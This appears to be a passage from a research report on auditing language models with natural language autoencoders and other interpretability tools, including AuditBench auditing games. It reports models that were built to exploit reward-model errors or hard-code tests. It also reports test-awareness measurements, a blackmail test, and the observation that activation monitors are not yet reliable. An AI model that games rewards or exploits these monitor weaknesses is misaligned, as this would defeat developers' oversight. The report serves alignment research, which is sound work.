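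The label was too coarse for the decision the auditor had to make, because it would also fit a model that solved every programming problem honestly. It was still a good reason to give the model an impossible programming problem and read the code it writes. Somebody who already knows the fault will immediately connect the label to it, so the judge's test can make a label look more useful than it is to an auditor who has to find the fault.

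Auditors also misread evidence that was stated in plain words. In one planted behaviour, the model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but auditors took it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

### Scoring text by rebuilding the activation

A feature label is a short phrase attached to a fixed feature. A natural language autoencoder instead writes several sentences about a single activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two further copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into text. The reconstructor gets only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. The researchers train both to make ĥ as close to h as possible, and measure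 success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 if the reconstructor recovers every activation exactly.

If the verbalizer wrote the same generic text for every activation, such as "this is part of a text", the reconstructor could do no better than produce h̄ each time, and the score would be 0. Text that distinguishes an activation from others lets the reconstructor estimate it better. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

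The score doesn't depend on whether the text is relevant to any question. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers. The first is +3 if the document is about cooking and −3 if it is about law. The second is +1 if the model is planning to cheat and −1 if it isn't. If all the values are equally common, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Text that gives only the topic leaves an error of 1 and scores 0.9, while text that gives only whether the model is planning to cheat leaves an error of 9 and scores 0.1. Training would therefore favour text about the topic, although an auditor would much rather know about the cheating. The agnostic explainer in Blattner and colleagues' analysis has the same weakness, because it summarises whatever varies most.

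Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't reward text for being insightful or even readable. They keep it readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction score rose. With it, the writing still got worse during training.

The verbalizer could also score well by copying the input. It can't copy everything, because its text is limited to about 500 tokens and the training documents were longer, but its explanations sometimes quote whole sentences. An overseer who already has the transcript learns nothing from these quotations.

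The paper includes five tests of whether the explanations contain particular facts, such as a user's occupation. Results improved with training, though sometimes only slightly (in one test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. The tests can therefore compare versions of the autoencoder, but they can't show that its explanations provide information beyond what is in the input. The benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined have the same limitation.

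### True themes and false details

Natural language autoencoders also produce explanations that contain made-up claims. To find out which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check those about the input text. For a document about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation could describe the theme correctly but name a source that the document never mentioned.

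Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Some of this difference is expected because broader claims are easier to satisfy, just as "location mattered" was true of more loan models than the precise claim about postcode. Most of the false details were related to the document's subject.

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the explanations for themes and confirming any finding by another method. This makes an auditor less likely to believe something false, but also makes the explanations coarser. The label about competitive programming was a correct theme but wasn't detailed enough.

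An auditor can keep some of the detail by looking for repetition, because true claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims made it worse by a larger amount on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

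All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Auditors care more about claims about what the model intends or suspects, but they have no similar record for checking those.

### An audit without the training data

The researchers tested the autoencoder in an auditing game with the model that Marks and colleagues had designed. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. It had then learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models; finding the odd habits wasn't enough. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game.

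| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Only the first stage, which contains the invented study | No benefit |
| All of it | More wins |

In the second row, auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. After that, they could predict an explanation that mentioned reward-model errors, although the same explanation could determine whether an auditor with no data to search won the game. Auditors with all the data should have done at least as well as those with only the first stage, but they did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. They could therefore still learn something from the autoencoder.

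Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of the three conditions. They had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of errors in reward models. These features could be entirely accurate and still not show auditors the underlying cause. The natural language autoencoder helped auditors find that cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. A second one, trained on activations from a later layer, often mentioned particular habits but not reward models, so the choice of layer can determine whether the text describes the habits or their cause.

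The explanations may not have come from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned about the invented study and could have relied on its own memory, as verbalizers did in one of Li and colleagues' tests. This matters less for finding the fault, which the copy shares, than for learning what the model was representing at a given moment.

A success rate of 12% to 15% also means that at least 85% of audits failed. If audits were independent, ten of them would have a 75% chance of at least one success at a 13% success rate, compared with 26% at a 3% rate. Somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. Anthropic describes the game as a toy model of misalignment and treats the results with caution.

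### What a weak auditor can hide

An auditing game measures a tool and an auditor together, so a low score could mean that the tool's outputs contain nothing useful or that the auditor couldn't use what they contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and a more capable auditor might easily have connected competitive programming to hard-coded tests. The simulated auditor in Guo and colleagues' toxicity audit also used only a small part of the information in the explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

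The results with assisted tools are good evidence that the auditor was often the obstacle. Assistance replaced the auditor's few prompts with many varied ones, without giving access to anything new about the model, and the share of games won with text continuation rose from about 35% to 58%.

A strong auditor can also make an explanation look uninformative. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably identified flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, so no tool could help much with those behaviours. As auditors get better at finding faults through conversation, the measured value of some tools will fall even though their outputs haven't changed. A result from AuditBench therefore applies to auditors of similar ability, and an overseer who plans to use a different auditor should run the games again.

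AuditBench's scoring also does little to penalise false alarms. Every model has a planted fault, and wrong guesses don't lower the score as long as one of the ten is right. A tool that made auditors suspicious of good models would lose points only for wasting their time. For a regulator deciding whether to block a release, those false alarms could be the most serious mistakes. They would also be hard to count in this benchmark, because the researchers didn't remove whatever odd behaviours Llama already had, so an auditor could report a real fault and be marked wrong.

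### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations, while a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be spread more widely.

Which tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Half of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. With assisted text continuation, auditors won up to 86.6% of games in one group of document-trained models, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations. A tool that makes a model continue raw text is well suited to a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault, but a model with a natural fault usually wouldn't have been trained on such documents.

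In the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and rarely disclosed their faults, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model whose fault arises naturally, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

Natural language autoencoders have helped researchers diagnose at least one fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it switched to Russian, and the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the first plausible cue, a mention of vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an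 answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

The explanations changed what the researchers did next, and the researchers confirmed the answer independently. But Anthropic chose to publish this case, and nobody investigated the same fault without the tool, so it doesn't give a success rate. Activation tools didn't help observers in the systematic test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, but that test involved predicting the effect of an edit, which is a different task from suggesting where to look. There is still little evidence that these tools help with natural faults.

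Some questions have no known answer to check an explanation against. One is whether a model suspects that it is being tested, which matters to developers because good behaviour in a safety test means less if it does. Explanations from the autoencoder indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations, even though the model hardly ever wrote about being tested. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same, which suggests that the measure can show which of two tests looks more artificial to the model. It can't give the true rate of suspicion, though. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

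*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants such tools anyway. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already uses monitors that turn activations into text, but as of December 2026 the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On that assessment, a report from such a monitor can justify investigating a model, but the lack of a report is weak evidence that the model is safe to release.
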